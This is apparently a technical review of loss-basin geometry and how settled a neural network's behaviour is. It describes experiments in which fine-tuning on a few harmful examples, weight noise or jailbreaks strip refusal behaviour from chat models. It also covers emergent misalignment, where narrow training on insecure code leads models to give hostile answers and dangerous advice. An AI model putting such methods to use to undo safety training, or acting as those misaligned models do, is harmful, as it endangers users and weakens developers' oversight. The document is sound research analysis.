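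In their next experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on cued images and then fine-tuned them on images without cues for 100 epochs. With a small or medium learning rate, the network usually stayed connected to its original version on cued images, and it kept using the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two versions and the network stopped using the cue. If every original training image had contained the cue, a barrier appeared even at small learning rates. Such a network had learned nothing about the images apart from the cue, so it had to develop a new mechanism to classify images without the cue.

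Connection and mechanism went together throughout, but the learning rate might explain both. A small learning rate keeps the weights close to where they started, which by itself could preserve the old mechanism and prevent a barrier. Distance between weights might also explain the BERT results, since the distance between copies predicted HANS scores about as well as the convexity gap did. Juneja and colleagues say this distance may matter most.

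### Creating a barrier on purpose

Lubana and colleagues then tried the reverse. If networks on opposite sides of a barrier use different mechanisms, pushing a network away until a barrier forms should make it give up the cue. They call the method connectivity-based fine-tuning. It starts from the network trained on cued images, $\theta_C$, and minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L(\theta;\text{clean}) + \mathbb{E}_t\big|\,L(\theta(t);\text{cued}) - 1\,\big| + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \bar h_k^{\text{cued}} - \bar h_k^{\text{clean}}\big\rVert^2.$$

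Here θ(t) is a random point on the line between θ and $\theta_C$, K is the number of categories, and $\bar h_k$ is the average activity of the network's second-to-last layer for images in category k. The first term trains the network to classify images without cues. The barrier term pushes the loss on cued images up to about 1 along the line. The last term, the invariance term, makes the network's internal activity similar with and without the cue.

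The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 networks. In the original training data, 60% of the images contained the cue, and all methods then used the same 2,500 clean images. "Image replaced" means the cue stays but the rest of the picture comes from elsewhere. A high score there shows the network follows the cue.

| Dataset and method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Image replaced |
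|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10, without barrier term | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10, without invariance term | 73.4 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 44.4 | 99.2 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100, connectivity-based | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
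| CIFAR-100, without barrier term | 44.7 | 99.8 | 17.5 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100, without invariance term | 43.2 | 59.4 | 36.5 | 12.5 |
| Dominoes, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.4 | 96.8 | 43.8 | 56.1 |
| Dominoes, connectivity-based | 72.0 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 9.9 |
| Dominoes, without barrier term | 77.1 | 94.9 | 63.2 | 32.7 |
| Dominoes, without invariance term | 74.2 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 6.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave good results on clean CIFAR-10 images and hardly weakened the cue. A developer who tested only on clean images would have preferred it to the connectivity-based method, at 75.7% against 74.1%. When the box pointed to the wrong category, however, its accuracy fell to 23.6%, while the connectivity-based network barely changed. (The row for ordinary fine-tuning uses a medium learning rate; a smaller one left the network even more dependent on the cue.)

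The method was less successful on CIFAR-100, where the correct cue still raised accuracy from 42.7% to 65.0%. With the cue in 90% of the original training images, the network followed it on 46.0% of the replaced images after this method, compared with 57.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The rows with one term missing show that the barrier's contribution varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100, removing the barrier undid nearly all of the improvement, while on CIFAR-10 the invariance term alone produced most of it. On Dominoes, training with the barrier but without the invariance term produced a network that was much less accurate with the correct cue than with no cue (40.4% against 74.2%). The network had learned to go against the cue, which is a different mechanism from the original but not the one Lubana and colleagues wanted.

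Some of the random points on the line are very close to the new network, so the barrier term also directly trains that network towards a loss near 1 on cued images. This is another reason to be careful about crediting the barrier, since part of the effect could come from training the network to do worse on those images, regardless of the loss in the middle of the line.

### The conjecture and its converse

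Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss line can join them, even after applying any of the architecture's symmetries.

Inferring behaviour from a shared basin requires the claim that connected networks have the same mechanisms. This is the converse of the conjecture and doesn't follow from it. Lubana and colleagues report that it generally held in their experiments, but say it has exceptions. Their example of an exception is a purely linear model, where a line of solutions connects any two solutions of the same equations, whatever features they use. The shape-and-background example is a case of this.

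Lubana and colleagues think such exceptions are mainly theoretical, and their appendix gives two arguments. One is a theorem about networks with a single hidden layer. If two such networks rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of neurons will connect them linearly. A feature's complexity here is the number of straight boundaries a network needs to read the label off it. They present the theorem as support for the conjecture, but its premise is that the mechanisms differ and its conclusion is that the networks aren't linearly connected, so it supports a restricted form of the converse.

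The theorem doesn't cover different features that are equally complex. Lubana and colleagues argue that gradient descent would learn all such features at once, so two trained networks would rarely rely on different ones. In the shape-and-background example, this is true of a run that starts with equal weights on both cues, but a run that starts with a preference for one cue keeps it. Such a preference is plausible in fine-tuning, which always starts from weights shaped by earlier training.

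The conjecture is hard to test. A counterexample would be two networks with the same invariances that no symmetry can connect, but failing to find a suitable symmetry doesn't show that there isn't one. Even if no symmetry connected two networks that matched on every listed feature, a defender of the conjecture could always suppose that they differed on an unlisted one. Researchers therefore have to fix the list before they can test the conjecture.

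Later papers sometimes drop the qualification about symmetries. For instance, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* summarises Lubana and colleagues' result as saying that a lack of linear connectivity indicates that two models rely on different attributes. Without the qualification this is false, because the pair of two-neuron networks discussed earlier compute the same function despite the barrier between them.

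### When a barrier should appear

A barrier on familiar data means that networks on the path between two trained networks handle familiar inputs badly. Two networks with different mechanisms therefore have a barrier between them only if mixing the mechanisms breaks something needed to handle those inputs. Whether this happens depends on how the networks implement the mechanisms.

We can see this by making the shape-and-background network deeper. Suppose the shape s passes through L weights in a row, $a_1,\dots,a_L$, and the background b passes through a separate route with weights $b_1,\dots,b_L$. The network adds up the results:

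$$f = a_1a_2\cdots a_L\,s + b_1b_2\cdots b_L\,b.$$

The shape network has all its a's equal to 1 and all its b's equal to 0, and the background network has the reverse. At the point t on the line between them, every a is 1 − t and every b is t. On familiar images, where s = b = y, the output is

$$f = \big((1-t)^L + t^L\big)\,y.$$

At the midpoint this is $2^{1-L}y$, so with squared error the barrier is $(1-2^{1-L})^2$.

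| Weights in each route (L) | Midpoint output on familiar images | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5y | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25y | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.002y | 0.996 |

With L = 1, this is the original example and there is no barrier. With more layers, each route's signal weakens at every step, and the two no longer add up to the right answer. The two networks at the ends still compute s and b whatever L is, so they disagree about unfamiliar images equally in every row. The barrier therefore reflects how badly the mechanisms mix rather than how much the answers differ.

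Reordering or rescaling neurons doesn't remove the barrier as long as the wiring keeps the two cues' routes separate. If both cues could reach the same neurons, we could rearrange the background network to use the same later weights as the shape network. Only the first layer would then differ, and the barrier would vanish for every L.

This suggests why barriers appeared so consistently in the experiments with planted cues. Finding a small box and recognising an animal call for different processing through many layers, so a half-and-half mixture is likely to do neither well. It also suggests when networks that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs will have no barrier between them. Two networks might share nearly all the processing that familiar inputs need and differ in one small component that matters only for unfamiliar ones. A mixture of the two would then still work on familiar data,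 whatever that component did.

### One basin, two algorithms

The 2023 forum post arguing against one algorithm per basin draws on grokking, the late switch from memorising examples to solving new ones. Researchers who analysed small networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) found that the circuits for the general solution start forming almost as soon as training begins. They develop in the same weights as memorisation, which determines nearly all of the output for a long time. Test loss drops only once the general solution is nearly accurate enough to take over.

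On this account, someone looking only at the loss partway through training could not tell that a second algorithm would emerge. The networks in these studies are far larger than their task requires, so the post says only that this may apply to other networks.

One commenter disputed the post, citing the work on BERT and on planted cues as evidence that, in more realistic settings, models lie in the same basin, up to reordering, if and only if they generalise in similar ways. This claim combines the conjecture with its converse, and neither paper establishes both. Another commenter objected that the papers' results concern straight lines, and that *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* itself uses curves to connect networks with different mechanisms.

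A commenter also challenged that paper's proof that such curves always exist. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that assumes all the best solutions are reordered copies of one another, which would rule out different mechanisms by assumption. The commenter later concluded that a second theorem cited in the paper does prove the claim, but only for networks with a layer of at least two neurons per training example. For CIFAR-10 that would be 100,000 neurons, far more than ordinary classifiers have in a layer. The curves researchers actually found don't depend on either theorem.

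The post and the papers also make different comparisons. The papers mostly compare finished networks, and find that those on opposite sides of a barrier often behave differently. The post is about a single network whose behaviour changes as it trains. It could be true both that a barrier separates two finished networks because they work differently, and that a half-trained network is still developing the algorithm that will later produce its behaviour.

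## Language models fine-tuned from one checkpoint

Developers often make several assistants from one pretrained language model by fine-tuning copies of its checkpoint (the weights saved at the end of pretraining) for different purposes. The copies may then differ in conduct that users care about, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user. Some of the BERT copies had loss barriers between them even though they started from one checkpoint. The weights of other fine-tuned models can be mixed without trouble, and people often describe those models as sharing a basin.

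### One basin for photographs and drawings

The best-known early evidence comes from image classifiers. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick hand drawings, with 50,000 images of each kind. They found no barrier in test performance or loss along the line between two copies fine-tuned on the same images. They did find a barrier between two networks trained on those images from random weights, even if both started with the same random weights.

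The photographs, clip art and drawings show the same 345 categories of object, so a network trained on one kind can also classify the others. Neyshabur and colleagues mixed the weights of a network fine-tuned on photographs with those of one fine-tuned on drawings, and tested the mixtures on clip art. Performance improved towards an equal mix. They take this and similar results as a sign that the networks fine-tuned on each of the three kinds of picture lie in one basin, despite having learned from quite different data.

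The fine-tuned networks also made different mistakes. On clip art, exactly one of two fine-tuned copies was right on 1,203 test images, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned copies make similar mistakes, but the fine-tuned copies also made far fewer mistakes overall. About 16% of each copy's mistakes were on images the other copy got right, compared with about 13% for the networks trained from scratch. By that measure, the copies in one basin had slightly less similar mistakes on clip art than the networks in different basins. On the X-rays, the fine-tuned copies' mistakes overlapped slightly more, on average, than those of the networks trained from scratch for each of the five diseases in the test, which supports Neyshabur and colleagues' conclusion.

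Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from earlier pretraining checkpoints. Starting from a later checkpoint improved accuracy after fine-tuning until about epoch 10 for the drawings, and until about epoch 60 for photographs and clip art. They suggest that the improvement stops when the model enters its final basin during pretraining. But if that basin is the same for all three kinds of picture, the model entering it can't explain both figures.

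They expected transfer between text tasks to work differently, and the BERT copies show that models with a common starting point don't always end up in the same loss basin. *AlphaWiSE* (2026), which mixes the weights of models that handle several kinds of data, therefore measures the loss at eleven points on the line between two models trained from a shared checkpoint.

### Mixing models tuned for different rewards

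Language-model developers often finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a second model, called the reward model, scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) asked whether models trained on different rewards can still be mixed.

The researchers started with LLaMA-7b, a language model already trained to follow instructions, and trained one copy for each reward. For summaries of news articles, one reward favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. They then averaged the two copies' weights in various proportions and scored the summaries that the averaged models wrote of test articles. They did the same for film reviews, answers to technical questions and a general assistant's replies.

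Their definition of linear mode connectivity uses rewards. For any shares $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, and for every reward $R_k$, they require

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

If we treat a low reward as a high loss, this condition is the absence of a barrier, applied to each reward separately and to mixtures of any number of models. The models can differ by any amount. For example, if one model scores 5 for completeness and 1 for accuracy, and another scores 1 and 5, an equal mixture of the two meets the condition if it scores at least 3 on both.

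Rame and colleagues plotted one reward against the other and found that the mixtures lay above the straight line between the two trained copies. They count this as support for their condition, but the result is slightly weaker than what the condition requires. In the example, a mixture that scored 2 for completeness and 4.5 for accuracy would also lie above the line, although the condition requires at least 3 for completeness.

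Mixing worked about as well as training a new model for every compromise between the two rewards, which takes more compute. Rame and colleagues compared the two methods by the area between each curve of results and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Mixing scored 0.367 against 0.340 for separate training on one set of news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. They also averaged the weights of four assistants trained on four different rewards and got a usable compromise.

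So models trained to maximise different rewards can lie in one basin, if we define the basin by those rewards. The measurements are scores for finished answers, and don't cover how well the mixtures predict ordinary text or how they behave in situations that neither reward model scores. Rame and colleagues expect the method to depend on a good pretrained starting point, which keeps the copies close together. Their theoretical argument covers a simplified case in which each reward is a quadratic function of the weights.

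### Adding and subtracting traits

One can also take the difference between two models and use it as an ingredient. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) gives the usual definition. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the pretrained weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the weights after fine-tuning on some task, the task vector is

$$\delta=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Adding several such vectors to the pretrained weights is meant to combine what the fine-tuned models learned, and subtracting one is meant to remove what that vector's model learned.

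*Personality Vector* (2025) applies this to character traits. It fine-tunes a language model to express a trait, takes the difference from the original weights, and adds α times that difference back to the original. Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between express the trait to an intermediate degree, and values above 1 express it more strongly than the fine-tuned model does. On a standard personality questionnaire, agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 with this method and from 3.0 to 4.2 with a rival method. Subtracting the difference also changed the scores.

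The evidence again concerns conduct, measured through questionnaires and the text the models wrote. The results suggest that a trait can vary smoothly along a line on which the model keeps working, but they don't establish how the loss behaves there. An ordinary barrier measurement wouldn't cover the whole experiment, because linear mode connectivity concerns only the stretch between two trained models, and the points with α above 1 or below 0 lie outside it.

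Other papers assume the geometry to explain why mixing works. For example, *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes a model that answers directly with one that reasons at length first, and uses linear mode connectivity, defined by the loss on the task, to explain why the mixtures are well behaved. Good results from a few mixtures are some evidence that this loss is flat along the line between the two models, but they leave the rest of the line unmeasured and are no evidence about other tasks.

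Developers would particularly like to remove sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling language models, describes work that changes sycophancy by adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs. The survey distinguishes this from arithmetic on weights, but the two are closely related, because adding the same vector to a layer's output for every input has the same effect as changing that layer's biases. A layer has a few thousand biases in a model with billions of weights, so this kind of change in behaviour can correspond to a change in a tiny fraction of the weights.

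Fine-tuning can have similar effects even on different starting models. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* compares models that match images with text, and measures how fine-tuning shifts the strength of their matches. When different models were fine-tuned on the same task, their shifts had an average similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The average was only 0.23 for one model fine-tuned on different tasks, so the task affected the direction of the shift more than the starting model did.

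### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Rewards and trait vectors are deliberate ways to change a model's behaviour, but fine-tuning can also cause large changes that nobody trained for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but some also gave hostile answers and dangerous advice when asked about unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

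*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effects were strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. The effects did not arise when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The comparison with educational code is the most informative here, because both versions of the training taught a model to produce insecure code, but only the version without the educational framing made it misbehave elsewhere.

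Other groups have found the same effect with different data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists bad medical advice and examples of cheating to obtain a reward, and notes that the effect also appears in reasoning models. It cites a finding that models learn broad misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour confined to the training task. However, it also cites an argument that very narrow datasets are unrealistic and that researchers should mix in ordinary data.

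A model can learn most of a narrow task before its broader behaviour changes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that, in open models being fine-tuned, emergent misalignment typically developed late, after 75% to 100% of the task learning was complete. Intermediate checkpoints were not available for GPT-4o, so the researchers reduced the learning rate to 3% of its usual value, which avoided 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. This result comes from a single choice of learning rate, but it gives two models from one checkpoint that do the task almost equally well and behave quite differently outside it.

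Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success. They varied the learning schedule to try to reach a different minimum, but found no strong cases of better general behaviour at the same or a lower training loss. The two results are compatible because a run that learns slowly or stops early can perform slightly worse on the task, and Zhang and colleagues were looking for runs that performed at least as well. They also found that the original model's internal activity on a test question helped to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. Some of the fine-tuned model's behaviour therefore depends on the original model.

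*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looks for that earlier contribution in a small set of directions in the model's internal activity. Adding activity along these directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned made it misbehave more often than the fine-tuned model did. Removing activity along them throughout fine-tuning eliminated misaligned answers. But performance on the narrow task also collapsed, so the model may have stayed well behaved because it had learned little.

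They also tried to prevent the change in weight space, by removing the same directions from the gradient, so that the weights they were training could not move along them. This made no difference to the misbehaviour:

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to general questions | Adherence to the narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.7% | 0.902 |
| Directions removed from the gradient | 26.6% | 0.819 |
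| Only those directions kept in the gradient | 11.5% | 0.507 |

The model evidently had other ways to produce the same behaviour. The experiments on activity and on gradients trained different sets of weights, so they can't be compared directly, but the table is a reason not to equate a disposition with one direction in weight space.

Studies of emergent misalignment show, from models' answers, that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can behave very differently. Sharing a checkpoint doesn't establish that they are in the same loss basin. Testing that requires measurements at points between the weights of the original and misaligned models, and the result depends on what is measured.

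### Basins of preserved behaviour

Some researchers measure behaviour directly as they change a model's weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the weights of four open chat models and gave each altered copy 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. They counted a request as successful if the answer contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases.

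Small random changes to the models' weights left the rate of refusal about the same. When the changes exceeded a certain size, refusals disappeared almost at once, although the models could still write fluently. Peng and colleagues use the term "safety basin" for the region of weights in which a model keeps refusing.

Fine-tuning can take a model out of this region quickly. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA2-7B-chat, one of the four models, complied with 0.2% of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. It complied with 85.2% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples and 95.4% after a hundred. When Peng and colleagues added a hundred examples of safe answers to the hundred harmful ones, the figure stayed at 0.2%. They plotted compliance on the plane through the original model and the two models fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples, with and without the safe answers. The model trained only on harmful examples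 had left the safety basin, while the one also trained on safe answers had stayed inside.

They conclude that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as the model stays within the basin. This is true by definition, because they define the basin as the region where the model still refuses harmful requests. The only way to tell whether a new model is in the basin is to test it on those requests.

The region also depends on the text that comes with the request. Peng and colleagues scored the safety of the region around each model out of 100. Removing the system prompt (the standing instructions that chat models usually receive before the user's message) lowered the score of one version of Mistral-7B from 74 to 21 without changing its weights. Four out of six jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's training, worked on LLaMA2-7B-chat. They worked less well on some slightly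 altered copies of the model, so the original was not at the safest point of its neighbourhood against them.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, extended the method to other abilities. They used tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming as well as AdvBench. Each answer counts as either a success or a failure, and the score S(θ) is the share of successes. A model has a σ-basin on a test if

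$$S(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[S(\theta+\epsilon)\big]\le\tau,$$

where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in every weight and τ is a small tolerance. In words, adding noise of this size costs the model hardly any of its average score.

For Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model, the safety score stayed at 100% with noise of up to 0.001 per weight. The mathematics score stayed at 84% and the general knowledge score at 76% up to 0.0015. The programming score fell from 88% without noise to 54% at 0.0045 and to zero at 0.006. The 32-billion-weight version had basins nearly twice as wide, and the half-billion-weight version had no clear basin.

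Both definitions concern how far a model can be moved in a random direction before a chosen behaviour breaks down, whereas a loss barrier concerns the loss along the line between two models. A model can have a wide safety basin whether or not it is linearly connected to another model. Two models with no barrier between them on ordinary text may still be separated by the edge of a safety basin, with one inside it and the other outside.

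### Why a short step can leave a wide basin

Chen and colleagues also used gradients to search for the direction that lowers the score fastest. They found no basin in that direction. All the abilities they tested were already gone at the smallest distance they plotted.

Both results can hold because the model has so many weights. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of D weights has a total length of about σ√D, which is about 251 for σ = 0.003 and 7 billion weights. Along any one fixed direction, however, the noise typically moves the weights by only σ, or 0.003. Because the noise is spread over billions of directions, it hardly tests the effect of fine-tuning, which moves the weights along just one.

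The distances that Chen and colleagues report show this difference. The last column divides each distance by σ to compare it with the noise's effect along a single direction.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Distance ÷ σ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 | 24 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca (general instructions), low learning rate | 0.25 | 83 |
| The same, higher learning rate | 3.14 | about 1,000 |
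| Difference from the base model | 25.98 | about 8,700 |
| Difference from Qwen's own later 1M version | 152.06 | about 51,000 |

All of these are shorter than 251, so Chen and colleagues place the models within the basin. But distance doesn't predict safety well. The later version from Qwen is about 2,000 times as far away as the model fine-tuned on harmful examples, yet the safety score was about as stable in the direction of the later version as it was under random noise. The score fell sharply in the direction of the harmful training, while the other abilities stayed intact.

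They also derive a guarantee that covers every direction. If the noisy original has an average score $p$, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance r, the noisy fine-tuned model scores at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 leaves a guaranteed score of 61%, and a move of 0.01 leaves 2%. At 0.071, the distance of the shortest run in the table, the guarantee is practically zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning always goes beyond the guaranteed region. They propose enlarging the basin by adding noise to the weights during pretraining, and in a small GPT-2 model this did reduce how much later fine-tuning damaged the model's earlier abilities.

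They applied the same approach to emergent misalignment. They computed the gradient directions for Betley's insecure code and for the secure code, then moved Qwen2.5-7B along each. The model kept its general knowledge for about the same distance in both directions, but its safety score fell much sooner in the insecure direction. Their explanation is that fine-tuning on insecure code takes the model out of its safety basin but leaves it inside its capability basin, so it becomes misaligned but stays competent.

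This is the most direct evidence here on the geometry of emergent misalignment, but the account partly restates what it is supposed to explain, because leaving the safety basin just means complying with more harmful requests. AdvBench also doesn't test for what surprised Betley and colleagues, which was that their models gave bad answers to harmless questions. And a straight line along one gradient differs from the path of an actual fine-tuning run, which recomputes its gradient at every step.

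### Which loss?

Peng and colleagues found that ability, unlike safety, declines gradually as the weights move away from the original. Chen and colleagues found flat basins for ability as well. They attribute the disagreement to the measure, saying that Peng's group used the probability a model gives to the correct answer, while Chen's group counted correct answers. A classifier's loss and its error differ in the same way. When Chen's group switched to probabilities, their basins also turned into smooth curves.

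Language models make this problem worse than image classifiers do, because developers train them in stages and each stage has its own loss. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{next piece}\mid\text{text so far})\big].$$

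It then learns to imitate example answers y to requests x, with a similar loss on much narrower data:

$$L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

In the reward stage, the model writes the answers itself, and the loss is the negative of their average score:

$$L_{\text{reward}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

Two models can share a basin for one of these losses and not for another, as a toy model with three weights, u, a and b, shows. It uses u for ordinary text, where the right value is 1. In chats it multiplies by a and then by b, and the combined multiplier in the example answers is 4. The reward model accepts any combined multiplier above 3. Model A has (u, a, b) = (1, 1, 4) and model B has (1, 4, 1), so their midpoint is (1, 2.5, 2.5).

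| Loss | Model A | Midpoint | Model B | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, (u − 1)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation, (ab − 4)² | 0 | 5.06 | 0 | 5.06 |
| Reward, 0 if ab > 3 and otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tested A and B on ordinary text or with the reward would conclude that they share a basin, but one who used the example answers would conclude that they don't. Even if the ordinary text contained some chats, the bound on rare inputs would limit how much they could add to the text-prediction barrier. All three losses could fail to detect a harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, if none of the data contained the trigger.

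The studies of real models use different losses too. *AlphaWiSE* measures the loss it uses to choose its mixtures. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* tests its language models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so its results are about text prediction. Rame and colleagues measured rewards, and Peng and colleagues measured refusals. Because of these differences, the finding that fine-tuned models share a basin doesn't show that a model with emergent misalignment shares one with the model it came from.

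Testing that claim would require measuring the text-prediction and imitation losses at points along the line between the two models. One could also measure the share of misaligned answers, but if that share rose steadily from one model to the other, the barrier would be zero even if the two models differed greatly.

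## What it means for behaviour to be settled

A barrier is only indirect evidence about behaviour, whichever loss we choose. A more direct test is to run the branching experiment and compare the finished copies' answers. This lets us define settled behaviour without mentioning basins.

### Counting matching answers

Take a set Q of probes, test inputs chosen to reveal the behaviour. The agreement at step k is the probability that two branches from that step, b and b′, end up giving the same answer, averaged over the probes:

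$$A(k)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\Pr\big[\text{answer}_b(x)=\text{answer}_{b'}(x)\big].$$

If A(k) is close to 1, the model has reached behavioural commitment on these probes. To find out whether early training is responsible, we need the same probability, $A_{\text{sep}}$, for two runs with different starting weights and different data orders. If A(k) is 95% and $A_{\text{sep}}$ is 60%, something the branches share has made them alike. If both are 95%, almost any run would have ended up behaving this way.

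In an invented example, developers make ten branches of a chat model at step k and find no barrier on ordinary text between any two of them. They ask each branch how to pick a lock. Five refuse and five comply, so the basin is settled at step k but this behaviour isn't. Of the 45 pairs of branches, 10 both refuse and 10 both comply, which gives 44% agreement. That is the lowest agreement ten branches can have, and tossing a coin for each branch would give 50% on average.

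Ten branches are too few to establish that a behaviour is settled. If one in ten of all possible branches would comply, a sample of ten would still contain only refusals 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one branch in twenty complies, developers would need 59 branches, all of which refuse. Chat models also usually pick their words at random, so two identical models that each refuse half the time would match on only half their answers. Developers can avoid these random mismatches by comparing each branch's most likely answer, or the probabilities of the answers.

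### Settled early or settled anyway

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and let p be the chance that a branch from a particular half-trained network ends up refusing. Two branches from that network agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Different runs may have different values of p at step k, and averaging over many runs gives

$$A(k)-A_{\text{sep}}=2\,\text{Var}(p).$$

Early training has therefore settled a behaviour to the extent that half-trained networks differ in p, their chance of ending up with it. If p is 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.1 in the other half, two branches of the same run agree 82% of the time and two separate runs agree 50% of the time. If p is 0.5 in every run, both figures are 50% and nothing is settled yet. If p is 1 in every run, both are 100%, and the behaviour is settled regardless of how early training differed between runs.

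The variance can't shrink as k grows, as long as the branches carry on training exactly as the original run would have. This is because each run's p at step k is the average of the values it could have at a later step. Average agreement can therefore only rise or stay level, and it reaches 100% at the end of training, when there is nothing left to vary. Nothing in this argument ties the rise to the moment when the barrier disappears, so all four combinations are possible:

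| | Behaviour settled | Behaviour not settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Basin settled** | The shape-and-background network | The ten invented chat-model branches |
| **Basin not settled** | BERT copies on passive sentences | BERT copies on sentences with subject and object swapped |

In the shape-and-background network, branches of one run end up identical, but a separate run can prefer the other cue. Many of the hundred BERT copies fine-tuned on MNLI had loss barriers between them. Every copy failed on nearly all the passive sentences, but their scores varied widely on sentences with subject and object swapped.

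### When the data decide

The BERT copies may all fail on passive sentences because they share pretrained weights. A clearer case of data forcing a behaviour comes from networks that share no weights. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trains small transformers to turn statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. Two rules fit every question in the training data. One moves the first such verb in the sentence, and the other moves the verb of the main clause, as English requires. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" under the first-verb rule and "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" under the English rule. On a test set of such sentences, a network that follows the English rule scores 100% and one that follows the first-verb rule scores 0%.

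The training data also contained statements that the network only had to copy. Qin and colleagues varied how many of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing". They trained 50 networks on each mixture, with different random seeds, and all the networks reached 100% accuracy on familiar questions.

When 1% of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, the networks consistently scored 0% on the unfamiliar sentences. The data alone settled the behaviour, whatever happened early in training. When 90% had such a clause, the results depended on the seed. Some networks settled near 100% and others near 0%, while the rest kept switching.

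Qin and colleagues describe a run as committed to a rule when it scores above 95% or below 5%. This differs from behavioural commitment, because a network can follow one rule perfectly at step k and still have branches that end up following different rules. Something close to this happened with the original data mixture. Soon after the training loss levelled off, every run scored 0%. The runs began to move towards the English rule only later, and many of them swung back and forth. A developer who tested the networks when the loss levelled off would have found the first-verb rule in all of them, but using that result to predict their final behaviour would have been wrong for many of them. Some runs were still unstable late in training, even though the learning rate had been falling throughout, so their final behaviour depended partly on when training stopped.

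These runs differ in both their starting weights and their data order, and Qin and colleagues didn't branch them, so the results give an idea of $A_{\text{sep}}$ but not of A(k). *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses a similar test with sequences of brackets, in which a network can learn either to check that the brackets nest properly or just to count them. A separate seed sets the order of the million training sequences, so two networks can be given the same starting weights and different data orders, which amounts to branching at step 0.

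### Settled against what?

A behaviour can survive one kind of disturbance but not another. The branching experiment tests only the effect of random data order and augmentation, not the effect of changing the dataset or deliberately retraining the model.

The size of the disturbance matters even when the data is the same. *The Butterfly Effect* changes one copy's weights instead of reordering the data. A tiny change to a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier between two trained ResNet-20s. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the network's initial weights, produced a barrier. So a large enough change to the weights can still move a network to another basin after reordering the data no longer can.

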